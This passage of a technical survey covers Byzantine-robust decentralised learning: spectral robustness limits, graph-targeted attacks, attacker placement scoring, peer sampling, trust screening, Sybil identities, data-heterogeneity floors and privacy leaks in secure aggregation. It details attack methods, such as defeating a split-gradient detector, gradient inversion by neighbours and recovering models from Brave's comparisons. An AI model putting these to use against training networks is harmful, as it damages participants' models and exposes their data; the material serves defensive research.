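The theorem shows that every method fails on at least one network at the limit. A method could still work on some networks beyond the limit, and a guarantee based on a graph property other than μ₂ might cover cases that μ₂ excludes.

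μ₂ alone can make a network look more fragile than it is, as the robust graphs of Sundaram and Gharesifard show. If one inner terminal is Byzantine in the earlier network of six inner and two outer terminals, the remaining seven have μ₂ of about 1.74, which puts the network past the limit for b = 1. But the whole graph is 3-robust, so local filtering still brings the honest terminals to consensus. The two results are compatible because the limit concerns a guarantee of smaller average error, while robustness guarantees consensus on some value within the honest range.

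### What earlier methods required

For a fully linked network with 100 honest terminals, the limit allows 49 Byzantine ones. The proofs for particular methods cover far fewer:

| Method | Condition | Byzantine terminals covered |
|---|---|---|
| CS₊ | 4b < μ₂ | 24 |
| Discarding, in the new analysis | 8b < μ₂ | 12 |
| NNA, in its original analysis | n ≥ 11f | 10 |
| IOS | 8b√\|H\| ≤ μ₂ | 1 |

With 10,000 honest terminals, IOS covers 12 Byzantine ones, while CS₊ covers 2,499.

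The table omits ClippedGossip because its condition, roughly cb ≤ γμ₂, contains a constant c that Gaucher and colleagues describe only as large. The factor γ is μ₂ divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. It equals 1 in a fully linked network but is about 0.1 in a ring of ten and 0.001 in a ring of 100. Sparsity therefore tightens the condition through both μ₂ and γ.

These conditions are all sufficient, so a method may still work well when they don't hold. To find where methods fail, researchers need attacks that exploit the graph.

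### Attacks designed for graphs

An attack on a server has one target, the average. In a network, an attacker can also try to stop the honest terminals from agreeing. He and colleagues designed an attack called Dissensus for this purpose. A Byzantine neighbour of terminal i sends xᵢ + ζaᵢ, where ζ sets the strength and

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ), summed over i's honest neighbours.

This direction points away from those neighbours, so the attack undoes what gossip is trying to do.

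Dissensus accounts for only the next round. Suppose a single link joins two groups of three terminals, one averaging 1 and the other −1. A terminal in the first group holds 0.5, its two neighbours hold 1.25, and it has no link to the other group. Dissensus pushes this terminal's value down, away from its neighbours' values but towards the other group's. Gossip within the first group soon removes the added disagreement there, but the two groups' averages are now slightly closer together.

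Gaucher and colleagues therefore ask which push does the most harm after many rounds. Differences inside a well-connected group disappear quickly, while a difference between two halves that are poorly connected to each other lasts. The longest-lasting pattern is the Fiedler vector, which gives μ₂ its value. Their attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, measures how strongly the current honest models already follow this pattern and strengthens it. In the example, it pushes every terminal in the first group up and every one in the second down.

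In the previous section's learning tests, Spectral Heterogeneity disrupted ClippedGossip, discarding and IOS more than Dissensus or A Little Is Enough did. The test network had a μ₂ of 16, so no method can guarantee progress with eight or more Byzantine neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues also ran plain averaging on this network, with its two groups of honest terminals starting at +5 and −5. They conclude that the theory correctly predicts the order of the methods' breaking points and that NNA fails before the limit.

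An attack can raise the training loss without making the model's predictions much worse. On CIFAR-10, with two groups of eight and one Byzantine neighbour per terminal, the training loss under Dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity sometimes changed without a matching change in test accuracy.

### Where attackers sit

Both b and μ₂ depend on which terminals are Byzantine, so a designer can't determine them from the network's layout alone. A Byzantine terminal might do little harm in one position, but if it is the only connection between two groups, it splits the honest network in two and μ₂ is zero.

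Most experiments ignore where attackers sit in the network, so a defence can look strong because its attackers happened to be in positions where they could do little harm. Gabrielli and Tolomei reviewed the placements in earlier work and found no common practice. The tests of UBAR placed attackers at random, while those of BALANCE fixed their positions in advance. In two of the ClippedGossip tests, He and colleagues attached extra Byzantine terminals to randomly chosen honest ones.

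Suppose an attacker can take over m terminals and wants the best ones. Trying every choice is hopeless, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten terminals out of 100, and each would need its own training runs. Gabrielli and Tolomei instead score a placement by how much weight the Byzantine messages carry at the honest terminals over T rounds:

(1/|H|) 1_Hᵀ (W + W² + … + Wᵀ) 1_B.

This is the drift formula from the first section, without the attack strength α and averaged over the honest terminals, which 1_H marks. (The ᵀ turns the column 1_H into a row, and the last power of W is the number of rounds.) The score is called Byzantine Placement Influence (BPI), and computing it needs no training.

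For example, take a line of five terminals with weights of 1/3 on each link and one attacker.

| Rounds | Attacker at the end | Attacker in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.333 |
| 100 | 19.3 | 19.9 |

In this small network, the middle position is twice as good for the attacker after one round but only 3% better after 100. Position matters for longer in a large, sparse network, where messages take many rounds to cross, and for attacks that fade after a few hops, such as backdoors.

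One cruder strategy places attackers at terminals with many links, and another, MaxSpAN-FL, spreads them out so that the areas they reach overlap as little as possible. BPI accounts for both link weights and overlap. Gabrielli and Tolomei report that BPI's placements were consistently among the most damaging across six families of graphs, both for attacks that spoil the whole model and for backdoors. The score assumes plain averaging, but they found that its placements were also effective against robust aggregation rules.

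Setting b is harder when attackers can choose their positions. A terminal in a large network will probably have only a few Byzantine neighbours if attackers are placed at random, but attackers who choose where to go may all surround the same terminal. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* points out that b then has to equal the total number of Byzantine terminals, which forces methods such as CS₊ to clip many more honest neighbours and greatly reduces their performance.

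### Can a network be as robust as a server?

Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning Be More Robust than Federated Learning?*, argue that it cannot. They describe attacks in which a Byzantine terminal steers the network to a model of its choice or shuts a chosen terminal out of the training, and demonstrate these attacks against self-centred clipping, the aggregation rule behind ClippedGossip. They attribute the weakness to abilities that decentralisation gives an attacker, so in their view a better rule would not remove it.

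With ten honest terminals, a server can in principle withstand nine Byzantine ones, since it needs only an honest majority. A fully linked network can withstand at most four, and CS₊ guarantees two. In a ring, no guarantee based on μ₂ covers even one. The limits are lower without a server mainly because a Byzantine terminal can send different messages to different neighbours.

But this comparison assumes an honest server. If the server is Byzantine, it can send any model to every terminal, and the share of honest terminals makes no difference. A decentralised network has no such single point of failure. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on how likely the server is to be Byzantine, which none of these theorems can determine.

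Networks may also do better than in the comparison so far, which holds the graph fixed. If terminals can change their neighbours, an attacker can't keep a good position, and the error may come much closer to that of a server.

### Drawing random peers each round

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* proposes a method called RPEL (robust pull-based epidemic learning). In each round, every honest terminal does the following:

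1. It updates its momentum with a new gradient and takes a step.
2. It draws s other terminals at random and requests their models.
3. It combines the s models with its own, using a robust rule made for servers.

In the experiments, the rule replaces each model with an average of the models closest to it and then takes the trimmed mean.

Requesting models is safer than sending them out unasked. If terminals had to accept every model sent to them, Byzantine terminals could send false models to everybody in every round. With requests, an honest terminal receives a model from a Byzantine terminal only if it has sampled that terminal.

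The sample has to be large enough that an unlucky draw doesn't give the attackers a majority. Suppose 10 of 100 terminals are Byzantine and each honest terminal samples s = 15 others per round. A sample contains 1.5 Byzantine terminals on average, but the 90 honest terminals draw 18,000 samples over 200 rounds, and in simulations the worst of them contained seven. Each terminal has to prepare for seven false models among 16 (its own and the 15 it samples), or 44%, although only 10% of the terminals are Byzantine. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* calls this 44% the effective adversarial fraction and chooses s by simulation so that the fraction stays below one half.

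The sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of terminals. In the largest simulation, with 100,000 terminals of which 10% were Byzantine, every sample of 30 had an honest majority in all 200 rounds. Samples of this size require 3 million model transfers per round instead of 10 billion. However, the margin is thin, since a direct calculation gives about a 6% chance that at least one sample during training has a Byzantine majority. If 20% of the terminals were Byzantine, the same calculation predicts more than 800 such samples.

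In the learning experiments, sampling six out of 20 terminals, three of them Byzantine, gave close to 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as contacting everyone. Other experiments, on MNIST, compared RPEL with CS₊, ClippedGossip and discarding, which ran on fixed random graphs with the same number of messages. Under two attacks, A Little Is Enough and Dissensus, RPEL was more robust, especially when each terminal had few neighbours, and its worst terminal consistently did better. The experiments did not check that the honest part of each fixed graph met the other methods' conditions, which is realistic but means that some of those methods were working outside their guarantees.

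*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* also claims that the lasting error caused by differences between the terminals' data is of order (f/n)·ζ², which matches the lower bound for training with a server. This would be the best reply to Raynal and colleagues, but the claim concerns only the order of the error, and the proof covers few attackers. The proof requires the aggregation rule's robustness constant, κ, to be below 1/6. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), as the first section explained, so fewer than one in eight of the models in a sample may be false. In the three main experiments, terminals had to prepare for 37.5% to 44% false models, so the theorem does not cover the good results there.

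Choosing peers at random also requires that every terminal can reach every other equally easily, which excludes sensors with short-range radios. The method assumes synchronous rounds as well. Without them, Byzantine terminals could slow down training by answering late.

### Learning whom to trust

When terminals can't choose freely, they can still choose among the neighbours within reach. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries*, from August 2026, proposes a method called DMTT for mobile devices whose links change as they move. Each device trains a model suited to its own data instead of one common model. In outline, terminal i does the following in each round:

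1. It records which neighbours it can reach and how reliable each link has been.
2. It asks each neighbour for a list of that neighbour's own links. If j has just delivered a message to i, then i must appear on j's list. A correct list counts in j's favour and a false one against it, and both counts fade by 10% per round.
3. It tests each neighbour's model on its own data, taking into account both the accuracy and how uncertain the model is.
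4. It rejects a neighbour if its trust score is below 0.25, if its model scores less than 60% of what i's own model does, or if the model is more than five times as long as i's own.
5. It ranks the remaining neighbours by a combined score and averages the models of at most five with its own.

The trust score is the favourable share of a neighbour's record, reduced if the record is too short to be reliable. If a neighbour starts with one favourable and one unfavourable count and then sends false information twice, its score falls from 0.5 to 0.32 and then to 0.23, which is below the threshold.

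The main test simulated 100 devices that learned to recognise physical activities from motion sensors. Between 10% and 80% of the devices were Byzantine. These left honest neighbours off their lists and sent models with heavy random noise added. On UCI HAR, a set of smartphone recordings with six activities, DMTT's accuracy was above 86% at every share of attackers, while plain averaging never exceeded 22%. DMTT gave Byzantine models zero weight in every run.

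A harder comparison is with devices that ignore their neighbours and train alone. On UCI HAR, DMTT beats this baseline with 10% to 30% Byzantine devices. With 40% to 60%, it reaches 88.0% to 90.7%, while training alone gives about 92%, and with 80% it reaches 90.8% against 92.7%. These results, from *Trust-Aware Topology Learning*, contradict the paper's claim that DMTT beats the baseline on both datasets at every share of attackers. When there are many attackers, DMTT does little harm, but the devices gain nothing from cooperating.

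The attack was also easy to detect because its noise had a standard deviation of 10 in every parameter. The length check alone rejects such a model, whatever its trust score, unless an honest model's parameters are typically larger than 2. An attacker who reported its links truthfully and sent a subtly false model would keep full trust, and only the test on the device's own data could stop it. BALANCE, a rival method, fell to 7.8% accuracy on UCI HAR with 70% Byzantine devices. This is unexpected, because its distance test should reject noise this large with the usual settings, and it withstood 80% malicious terminals in its designers' tests.

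DMTT's theory assumes that screening works, but also bounds the damage if it doesn't. If honest devices give Byzantine models a total weight δ, and those models have length Θ, the bound contains the term 8δ²Θ²/η², where η is the learning rate. The tests used η = 0.01, which makes this term 80,000 δ²Θ², so the guarantee is useful only if screening is almost perfect.

The simulated network was also dense. Each device could reach others within 40 units on a 100-by-100 map whose edges wrap around. That range covers about half the map, so each device had about 50 neighbours to choose from. The simulation doesn't show whether the method would find enough good neighbours among only four or five.

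### False identities

All the limits in this section count terminals or links, so they assume that one attacker can't use false identities to pose as many terminals, which is called a Sybil attack. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* assumes a fixed set of terminals, and *Trust-Aware Topology Learning* assumes a fixed set of devices with persistent identities that sign their messages. Neither paper explains how to keep false identities out.

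Random sampling is sensitive to extra identities registered by attackers. In the example with 100 terminals, ten of them Byzantine, suppose the attackers register five more identities. Over 200 rounds, the expected number of samples in which at least half of the 16 models are false rises from about 0.03 to 1.8. The attackers don't need to get near the honest terminals, because those terminals draw the new identities in their own random samples.

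In a fixed graph, false identities add to b only if they obtain links to honest terminals. An operator who controls which terminals may link can therefore keep b small even if an attacker registers thousands of identities. Where links form automatically, as between devices in radio range, one Byzantine device could appear as several neighbours and raise b at every honest terminal nearby.

Signatures don't solve the problem, because they can't prove that two keys belong to different people. Under DMTT, a device believes a report about a distant link once enough different neighbours have confirmed it, so an attacker with several identities could confirm its own reports. It could also abandon an identity whose trust score had fallen and return under a new one, unless joining the network requires spending resources or getting someone's approval.

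## How accurate can the model be when honest terminals hold different data?

The model may be inaccurate even when the number of Byzantine terminals is below every limit in the previous section. A terminal that keeps sending unusual gradients may be Byzantine, or it may belong to a hospital that treats a disease no other hospital sees.

### The same messages, two correct answers

Suppose ten terminals train a model with a single parameter, x, and at most one of them is Byzantine. Each has the loss ½(x − a)² with its own value of a. Nine terminals report a = 0 and the tenth reports a = 9.

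| | Tenth terminal is Byzantine | One of the other nine is Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Honest values | nine 0s | eight 0s and one 9 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 1 |

As in Su and Vaidya's impossibility argument, the messages are the same in both cases, so a method must return the same number in both. The best choice is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in either case.

The size of the error follows from a more general version. Let f of n terminals claim a = D and the others a = 0. If those f are Byzantine, the correct answer is 0. If f of the others are Byzantine, a share p = f/(n − f) of the honest terminals hold D, and the correct answer is pD. Any answer is off by at least pD/2 in one of the two cases. In the second case, the honest gradients have a variance of ζ² = p(1 − p)D². For this loss, the gradient of the average honest loss equals the error, so the worst squared gradient is at least

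p²D²/4 = f/(4(n − 2f)) · ζ².

With ten terminals, this floor is 3% of ζ² for one Byzantine terminal, 8% for two, 19% for three and 50% for four. More training doesn't lower the floor, because both explanations remain possible. The floor applies even when a server receives every message. It is a worst case, though, and some sets of honest losses allow a better result.

### Learning is as hard as averaging

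*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) studies the problem without a server. All terminals can message each other, but messages may be arbitrarily late. The terminals hold different data, and the losses need not be convex. The main result is that learning in this setting is equivalent to a simpler task called averaging agreement.

In averaging agreement, each terminal starts with a vector. The honest terminals must end up with nearly the same vector, and it may be at most C times as far from the honest average as the two most distant honest starting vectors are from each other. The equivalence works in both directions:

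- A procedure for averaging agreement gives a learning method. In each round, the terminals run it on their gradients, take a step, and run it again on their models. The gradient of the average honest loss then shrinks to about CK, where K is the largest difference between two honest gradients.
- A learning method gives a procedure for averaging agreement. A terminal with the vector v trains with the loss ‖x − v‖². The average of these losses is lowest at the average of the vectors, so a method that trains accurately also finds that average.

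No learning method can therefore have a better constant in general than the best averaging procedure.

Late messages make the constant C worse. As in MoNNA, a terminal can wait for only n − f vectors, counting its own. Suppose n = 7 and f = 1. Five terminals hold 0, one holds 1, and the seventh is late. If the terminal with 1 is Byzantine and the late one is honest and holds 0, all honest terminals agree, so they must stay at 0. But if one of the five is Byzantine and the late terminal is honest and holds 1, the honest average is 1/3. The six terminals exchange the same messages in both cases, so they still settle on 0. In general, this argument shows that C is at least 2f/(n − f), twice the bound it gives when every message arrives on time.

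El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose two procedures. The first uses minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the vectors that lie closest together. It needs n ≥ 6f + 1, and for large networks its C is the best possible up to a constant factor. The second uses the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and a reliable broadcast, which prevents conflicting messages as in MoNNA. It needs n ≥ 3f + 1, which is the best possible, but its accuracy guarantee is weaker. With 100 terminals, the first tolerates 16 Byzantine terminals and the second 33.

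### When the exact answer is possible

The two-case argument works only because the honest terminals may prefer different models. *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2020) shows that, for convex, differentiable losses, the floor disappears exactly when the honest losses have 2f-redundancy. This means that any n − 2f honest terminals would find the same best models on their own as all the honest terminals would together.

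For example, take four terminals with f = 1 and a model with two parameters, u and v. The three honest terminals have the losses

(u − 1)², (v − 2)² and (u + v − 3)².

No honest terminal can find the best model alone, because the first has data only about u, the second only about v, and the third only about their sum. But any two of their losses are both zero only at (u, v) = (1, 2), so the honest terminals have 2f-redundancy.

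Suppose the Byzantine terminal claims the loss (u − v − 5)², which is zero on a line that crosses the three honest lines at (1, −4), (7, 2) and (4, −1). The point (1, 2) is the only one where three of the four claimed losses are zero, so the honest terminals can tell that it is the answer. No other false line would mislead the honest terminals, because a wrong point with three zero losses would have to lie on two honest lines, and those cross only at (1, 2).

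Part of the proof that redundancy is necessary starts with a method that is always exact. If every terminal is honest, the gradients at the method's answer add up to zero. If terminal i is instead Byzantine but sends the same messages, the answer can't change, so the other terminals' gradients must also add up to zero. Terminal i's gradient must therefore be zero. The same holds for every terminal, so the answer minimises each loss separately.

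So the honest terminals' data may differ, as long as one model is best for all of them. In the example, the honest gradients differ widely at most models but are all zero at (1, 2). Hospitals with different patients could meet this condition if a single model were the best possible for each hospital. They would not meet it with a model too simple to fit all the patients.

### A decentralised algorithm that uses redundancy

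Gupta and Vaidya prove their result for a server and note that terminals in a fully connected network can simulate the server through Byzantine broadcast if f < n/3. Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, give a lighter method for such networks. Each terminal starts at a model that minimises its own loss. In each round, it then does the following:

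1. It sends its model to all the others.
2. It discards the f received models farthest from its own.
3. It moves towards the remaining models, then projects the result, which means that it jumps to the nearest model that minimises its own loss.

In the example, the first terminal always returns to u = 1 and uses the other terminals only to find v. The projection therefore preserves whatever a terminal's own data determine.

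The theorem assumes that each honest loss is smooth, with the constant written μ instead of L, and that the average honest loss is strongly convex with constant λ. With redundancy and a small enough step, the honest models converge geometrically to the exact optimum if

f/(n − f) < (√(1 + λ/μ) − 1)².

Since λ can't exceed μ, the right-hand side is at most 0.17, so fewer than 15% of the terminals may be Byzantine. The right-hand side reaches 0.17 when λ equals μ. In that case, every honest loss has a unique minimum, and redundancy makes it the same for all of them, so each honest terminal could have found it alone.

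The limit on f/(n − f) is much stricter in cases like the example, where λ = 2/3 and μ = 4. It is 0.006 there, while f/(n − f) is 1/3. If each terminal's quadratic loss depends on a single combination of d parameters, λ/μ is at most 1/d. With 100 parameters, the theorem covers at most about one Byzantine terminal for every 40,000 honest ones. The projection is another obstacle, since nobody can compute all the minimisers of a neural network's loss.

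### When redundancy nearly holds

Exact redundancy is rare in practice. Even if all data come from a common source, each terminal has a finite sample, and its best model differs slightly from everybody else's. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, by Liu, Gupta and Vaidya in 2021, therefore allows a gap. The best model for any n − 2f honest terminals may be up to a distance ε from the best model for a group of n − f that contains them. No deterministic method can then guarantee an error below ε, and a server can guarantee 2ε as follows:

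1. For each group of n − f reported losses, it finds the best model and measures how far this is from the best model of any n − 2f members.
2. It picks the group in which the largest of these distances is smallest, and returns that group's best model.

The 2ε comes from adding two distances of at most ε each. An all-honest group has no distance above ε, so the chosen group has none either. At least n − 2f members of the chosen group are honest, and their best model is within ε of both the returned model and the honest optimum.

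Suppose three honest terminals have quadratic losses with minimisers 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the right answer is 1.1. Any two of them would give 1.05, 1.1 or 1.15, which is at most 0.05 from the right answer, so ε = 0.05. If the Byzantine terminal claims 1.3, the group 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 looks as consistent as the honest one. The server may choose that group and return 1.2, which is off by exactly 2ε. A claim of 100 would not change the result. The method is mainly of theoretical interest, because a large network has too many groups to check.

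If the losses have nothing in common, Gupta and Vaidya offer a weaker guarantee for non-negative losses. For some group containing all but f of the honest terminals, the returned model's total loss is no higher than the lowest total loss any single model could achieve across all the honest terminals. The model may still be useless for the other f, which could include the hospital with the rare disease.

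### Exact convergence by identifying the attackers

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, try to remove the attackers instead of limiting their influence. Their method, DRSGD-ByMI, has three phases:

1. Warm-up. The terminals train with an existing secure method, such as UBAR, IOS or BALANCE, until their models are similar.
2. Detection. Each terminal splits some of its data into two halves, computes a gradient on each, and sends both to its neighbours. Every terminal scores its neighbours and stops listening to the suspicious ones.
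3. Optimisation. The terminals continue with ordinary gossip and gradient steps on the links that are left. One terminal may have cut a link that the other still uses, so influence can become uneven, and each terminal rescales its gradient to correct for this.

To score neighbour j, a terminal first computes a robust average ĝ of the gradients from the first halves of the data. In its simplest form, the score is the inner product of gⱼ⁽¹⁾ − ĝ and gⱼ⁽²⁾ − ĝ, where gⱼ⁽¹⁾ and gⱼ⁽²⁾ are the gradients from the two halves of j's data. If j is honest, the differences are mostly independent noise, and the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. If j's data come from a different source, both gradients deviate from ĝ in the same direction, so the score is large and positive.

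The negative scores also help to set the threshold. Suppose seven honest neighbours score −4, −3, −1, −1, 1, 2 and 2, and five Byzantine ones score 15, 18, 20, 22 and 30. With a threshold just above 3, the terminal rejects five neighbours. One score, −4, is at least as far below zero as the threshold is above it, which suggests that about one of the five rejected neighbours could be honest. That estimate, 20%, meets the target used in the experiments, and any lower threshold would raise the estimate above the target.

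Under the theorem's conditions, the squared gradient shrinks towards zero at the rate 1/√(mK), where m is the number of honest terminals and K the number of rounds. This is the best rate even without attackers. The method escapes the floor because its assumptions exclude one of the two cases in the opening example:

- All honest data come from a common source, so a terminal with a truly different loss can't be honest.
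- Each Byzantine terminal's data come from another source, and the difference is large enough to stand out from the sampling noise.

If honest terminals held different data, the test would probably remove those with unusual data, since both halves of their data would also deviate in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues leave this case to future work, along with attackers that change their behaviour over time. An attacker that acts honestly until the detection phase ends would keep all its links.

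An attacker who knows the test could also defeat it by sending ĝ + v for one half and ĝ − v for the other, which gives a negative score. If two of the five Byzantine neighbours in the example scored −40 this way, the threshold would rise to 40 and the terminal would reject no neighbours. The paper's data model excludes this attack, but the full Byzantine threat model allows it.

The main experiments used 150 terminals, 20% of them Byzantine, connected by half of all possible links and with data from a common source. Detection ran after 30 or 100 of the 500 rounds. The table shows the honest terminals' accuracy on MNIST in per cent, first with the warm-up method alone, then with identification.

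| Attack | UBAR | IOS | BALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images mixed with noise | 93.3 → 97.2 | 95.2 → 97.4 | 86.5 → 97.1 |
| Shifted gradients | 93.3 → 97.4 | 76.3 → 96.9 | 97.3 → 97.3 |
| Reversed honest average | 93.0 → 97.6 | 10.9 → 97.4 | 97.2 → 97.3 |

Identification helped UBAR and IOS under every attack, but it helped BALANCE only under the first. Detection found every Byzantine neighbour in these nine tests. Between 4% and 40% of the rejected neighbours were honest, but rejecting them did little harm because the network was so dense.

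Missing an attacker is much worse, because the last phase has no other defence. When only 10% of the terminals were Byzantine and reversed the honest average, accuracy fell to 78.9%, even though 99.7% of the honest terminals caught all their Byzantine neighbours after a UBAR warm-up. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, accuracy fell to between 69% and 80% when 30% of the terminals were Byzantine and had noisy images.

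### When the plain average is good enough

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker. Label poisoning is a form of data poisoning in which only the labels are false. For example, an attacker might label harmful posts as safe when terminals train a content filter.

The opening example shows why averaging can do well here. A rule that discards the outlier returns 0, an error of 1 if the terminal with 9 is honest. The average returns 0.9, an error of 0.9 if that terminal is an attacker. The average therefore has the smaller worst-case error as long as an attacker can't report more than 9. Averaging becomes dangerous when an attacker can report a much larger value, such as a million.

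False labels limit the attacker in this way. In softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, changing the label of an image can change its gradient only by a bounded amount. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned terminal's gradient and the honest average gradient ∇F_H, and δ the poisoned share of the whole network. Gossip with symmetric weights preserves the average of all the models, so training stops changing that average when

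(1 − δ)∇F_H + δg̃ = 0,

where g̃ is the average poisoned gradient. It follows that ∇F_H = −δ(g̃ − ∇F_H), whose length is at most δA. The graph doesn't appear in this bound, so the position of the poisoned terminals doesn't affect the final error.

For robust rules, the local share δ_max matters instead. This is the largest poisoned share among the models that any honest terminal combines, including its own. Let ξ be the largest distance between one honest terminal's gradient and the honest average. If the data differ so much that A and ξ are of the same order, Peng and colleagues prove that the squared gradient is of order δ²ξ² for the weighted mean and δ_max²ξ² for the best robust rule of a certain class. The class contains rules that return the majority's vector whenever all honest inputs agree, such as the trimmed mean and IOS, but not ClippedGossip. (These errors contain the square of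 the poisoned share because ξ measures the most unusual terminal, while ζ² is an average over all honest ones.)

The experiments used ten terminals, one of them poisoned, on three graphs. The poisoned terminal replaced each label b with 9 − b on MNIST and with 99 − b on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs.

| Graph | δ | δ_max | Result with strongly differing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two well-connected groups | 1/10 | 1/9 | weighted mean among the best |
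| Line, with the honest terminals cut in two | 1/10 | not given | weighted mean best |
| Fan, with the honest terminals in a line | 1/10 | 1/3 | weighted mean best |

On the first graph, δ² and δ_max² are 0.010 and 0.012, which are too close for a result about orders of magnitude to predict which method will be more accurate. On the fan, they differ by a factor of 11. The honest part of the fan is also so sparse that the convergence theorem for robust rules doesn't apply. When the data came from a common source, all methods did well on the first two graphs, and robust rules such as IOS did better than the others on the fan. With mildly different data, IOS and a similar rule called FABA did best on the first graph.

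The design with strongly differing data favours the mean. On MNIST, each terminal had images of only one digit. If the ten terminals had ten different digits, as the set-up suggests, no honest terminal had images of the poisoned terminal's digit, so the false labels didn't conflict with any honest terminal's data. In that case, a robust rule that rejected an honest terminal could also lose all the data for that terminal's digit.

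The weighted mean also did well on the line because the poisoned terminal passed on what it learned from each side. A Byzantine terminal in the same position could send arbitrary values to each side, and the mean would offer no protection. The mean is therefore safe only if something forces all terminals, including those with false labels, to follow the protocol.

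## Can encryption or audits protect training without a server?

Filters such as trimming, UBAR and BALANCE inspect neighbours' models, but a model can reveal a lot about its training data. A hospital that sends its model to ten neighbours for checking also gives them a chance to learn about its patients.

### What a neighbour can learn

*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) measures this leak with two kinds of attack. In membership inference, the attacker guesses whether a particular example was in someone's training data. In gradient inversion, the attacker reconstructs the examples by searching for images that would have produced the observed gradient.

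Membership inference works better without a server because each terminal's model is influenced most by its own data and its neighbours' data. In a chain of five terminals, an update from one end has 1/54 of its strength when it first reaches the other end, while an update from that terminal's nearest neighbour arrives at 1/2. With an honest server, a participant sees only the average of all updates. Pasquini and colleagues found that neighbours' models leaked membership even when the network's average model did equally well on training data and new data. At that point, the server's average leaked almost nothing. The difference disappeared once all terminals held the same model.

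Adding links reduces this leak but makes gradient inversion easier. A terminal's message combines its old model with a gradient step, so an attacker needs the old model to isolate the gradient. Suppose a victim has two neighbours, one honest and one an attacker, who are also linked to each other. In the last round the victim sent 2, the attacker 4 and the honest neighbour 6, so the attacker knows that the victim now holds the average, 4. If the victim next sends 3.9 and the step size is 0.1, its gradient was 1. Pasquini and colleagues used gradients obtained this way to reconstruct recognisable photographs from a batch of 16.

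This calculation requires the attacker to be linked to all of the victim's neighbours, which is impossible in a large ring. But any neighbour can calculate the victim's first gradient if all terminals start from the same model, and can calculate later gradients once the terminals reach consensus.

An attacker that sends false models can learn even more. Under plain averaging, it can choose the victim's next model, because one false value can shift an average to any result. It picks a model whose gradients reveal unusually much about the victim's data, then reads the victim's reply in the next round. It can also send a victim's model back to it, which makes the victim overfit to its own data.

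Robust aggregation makes a model harder to take over but can leak more information about a terminal's data. Pasquini and colleagues tested the clipping rule behind ClippedGossip and found that it tended to amplify their echo attack. A terminal that limits its neighbours' influence ends up with a model that depends more on its own data.

They conclude that decentralised learning offers no privacy advantage over training with a server. This is convincing for networks where any terminal can link to any other, because a well-connected terminal can then see as much as a server does. It is less convincing for sensors with short-range radios, because an attacker can't freely choose its neighbours.

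### Computing with hidden numbers

Secure multi-party computation lets terminals calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. In the simplest form, each terminal splits its number into random shares that add up to it. With arithmetic modulo 100, one terminal can split 7 into 31, 58 and 18, and another can split 5 into 60, 22 and 23. Each of three terminals receives one share of each number and adds its two shares, which gives 91, 80 and 41. These sum to 212, or 12 modulo 100, which is the sum of 7 and 5, and no terminal has seen another's number.

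Multiplication takes more work. To multiply two secret numbers, say 7 and 5, the terminals need shares of two random numbers and their product, prepared in advance, such as a = 3, b = 9 and c = 27. They reveal only the differences 7 − 3 = 4 and 5 − 9 = −4, which look random to anyone who doesn't know a and b. The product is then c + 4b − 4a − 16 = 35, which they can calculate from their shares. Comparing two numbers takes many such steps, which is a problem for robust rules because they compare and sort constantly.

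Hiding the inputs doesn't protect them if the output reveals them. Pasquini and colleagues point out that two colluding terminals can arrange to receive sums that differ by one victim's model, then subtract one sum from the other to recover that model. This works however the sums are calculated.

### Brave: trimming with masked models

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Brave*, apply the trimmed mean to hidden models. All terminals must be able to reach each other, and each round has four stages:

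1. Commitment. Each terminal publishes a sealed version of its model, which hides the values but prevents the terminal from changing them later.
2. Comparison. Every two terminals hide their models behind the same total mask and send the results to the others, which can then tell which value is larger in each coordinate.
3. Trimming. The terminals accept an ordering if more than 2f of them report it. They then trim each coordinate.
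4. Aggregation. The remaining terminals add masks that cancel in the sum. Everybody checks the sum against the sealed versions and can identify a terminal that cheated.

The number of terminals N must exceed 3f + 2 because the two terminals being compared don't judge themselves, and more than 2f of the other N − 2 must be honest. The broadcast stages and the final model both rely on Byzantine agreement, so all honest terminals end each round with the same model.

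The comparison stage has a serious flaw because it reveals the exact difference between two terminals' values. Suppose P holds 2 and Q holds 6, with masks of 10 and 25. P sends Q the number 12, and Q sends P the number 31. Each adds its own mask to the number it received, so P gets 41 and Q gets 37, and both send these totals to the other terminals. Both totals contain the same two masks, so the other terminals can tell that Q's value is larger, but they can also subtract 37 from 41 to learn that it is larger by exactly 4.

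That is enough to recover every model. Suppose six terminals hold the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 100, and f = 1. After trimming, the published sum is 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 15. The terminal with 4 subtracts its own value and finds that the other three add up to 11. It knows from the comparisons that two of them exceed the smallest by 1 and 4. The smallest is therefore (11 − 5)/3 = 2, and the remaining values follow. Xu and colleagues claim that a curious terminal can't learn another's model unless it colludes, but they analyse each masked message separately and don't account for what a terminal can learn by combining them.

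Brave also sends far more data than ordinary training. With ten terminals, its comparison stage takes 720 messages, each containing four vectors as long as the model, while ordinary training would require sending 90 models. Xu and colleagues report no running times and leave reducing the complexity to future work.

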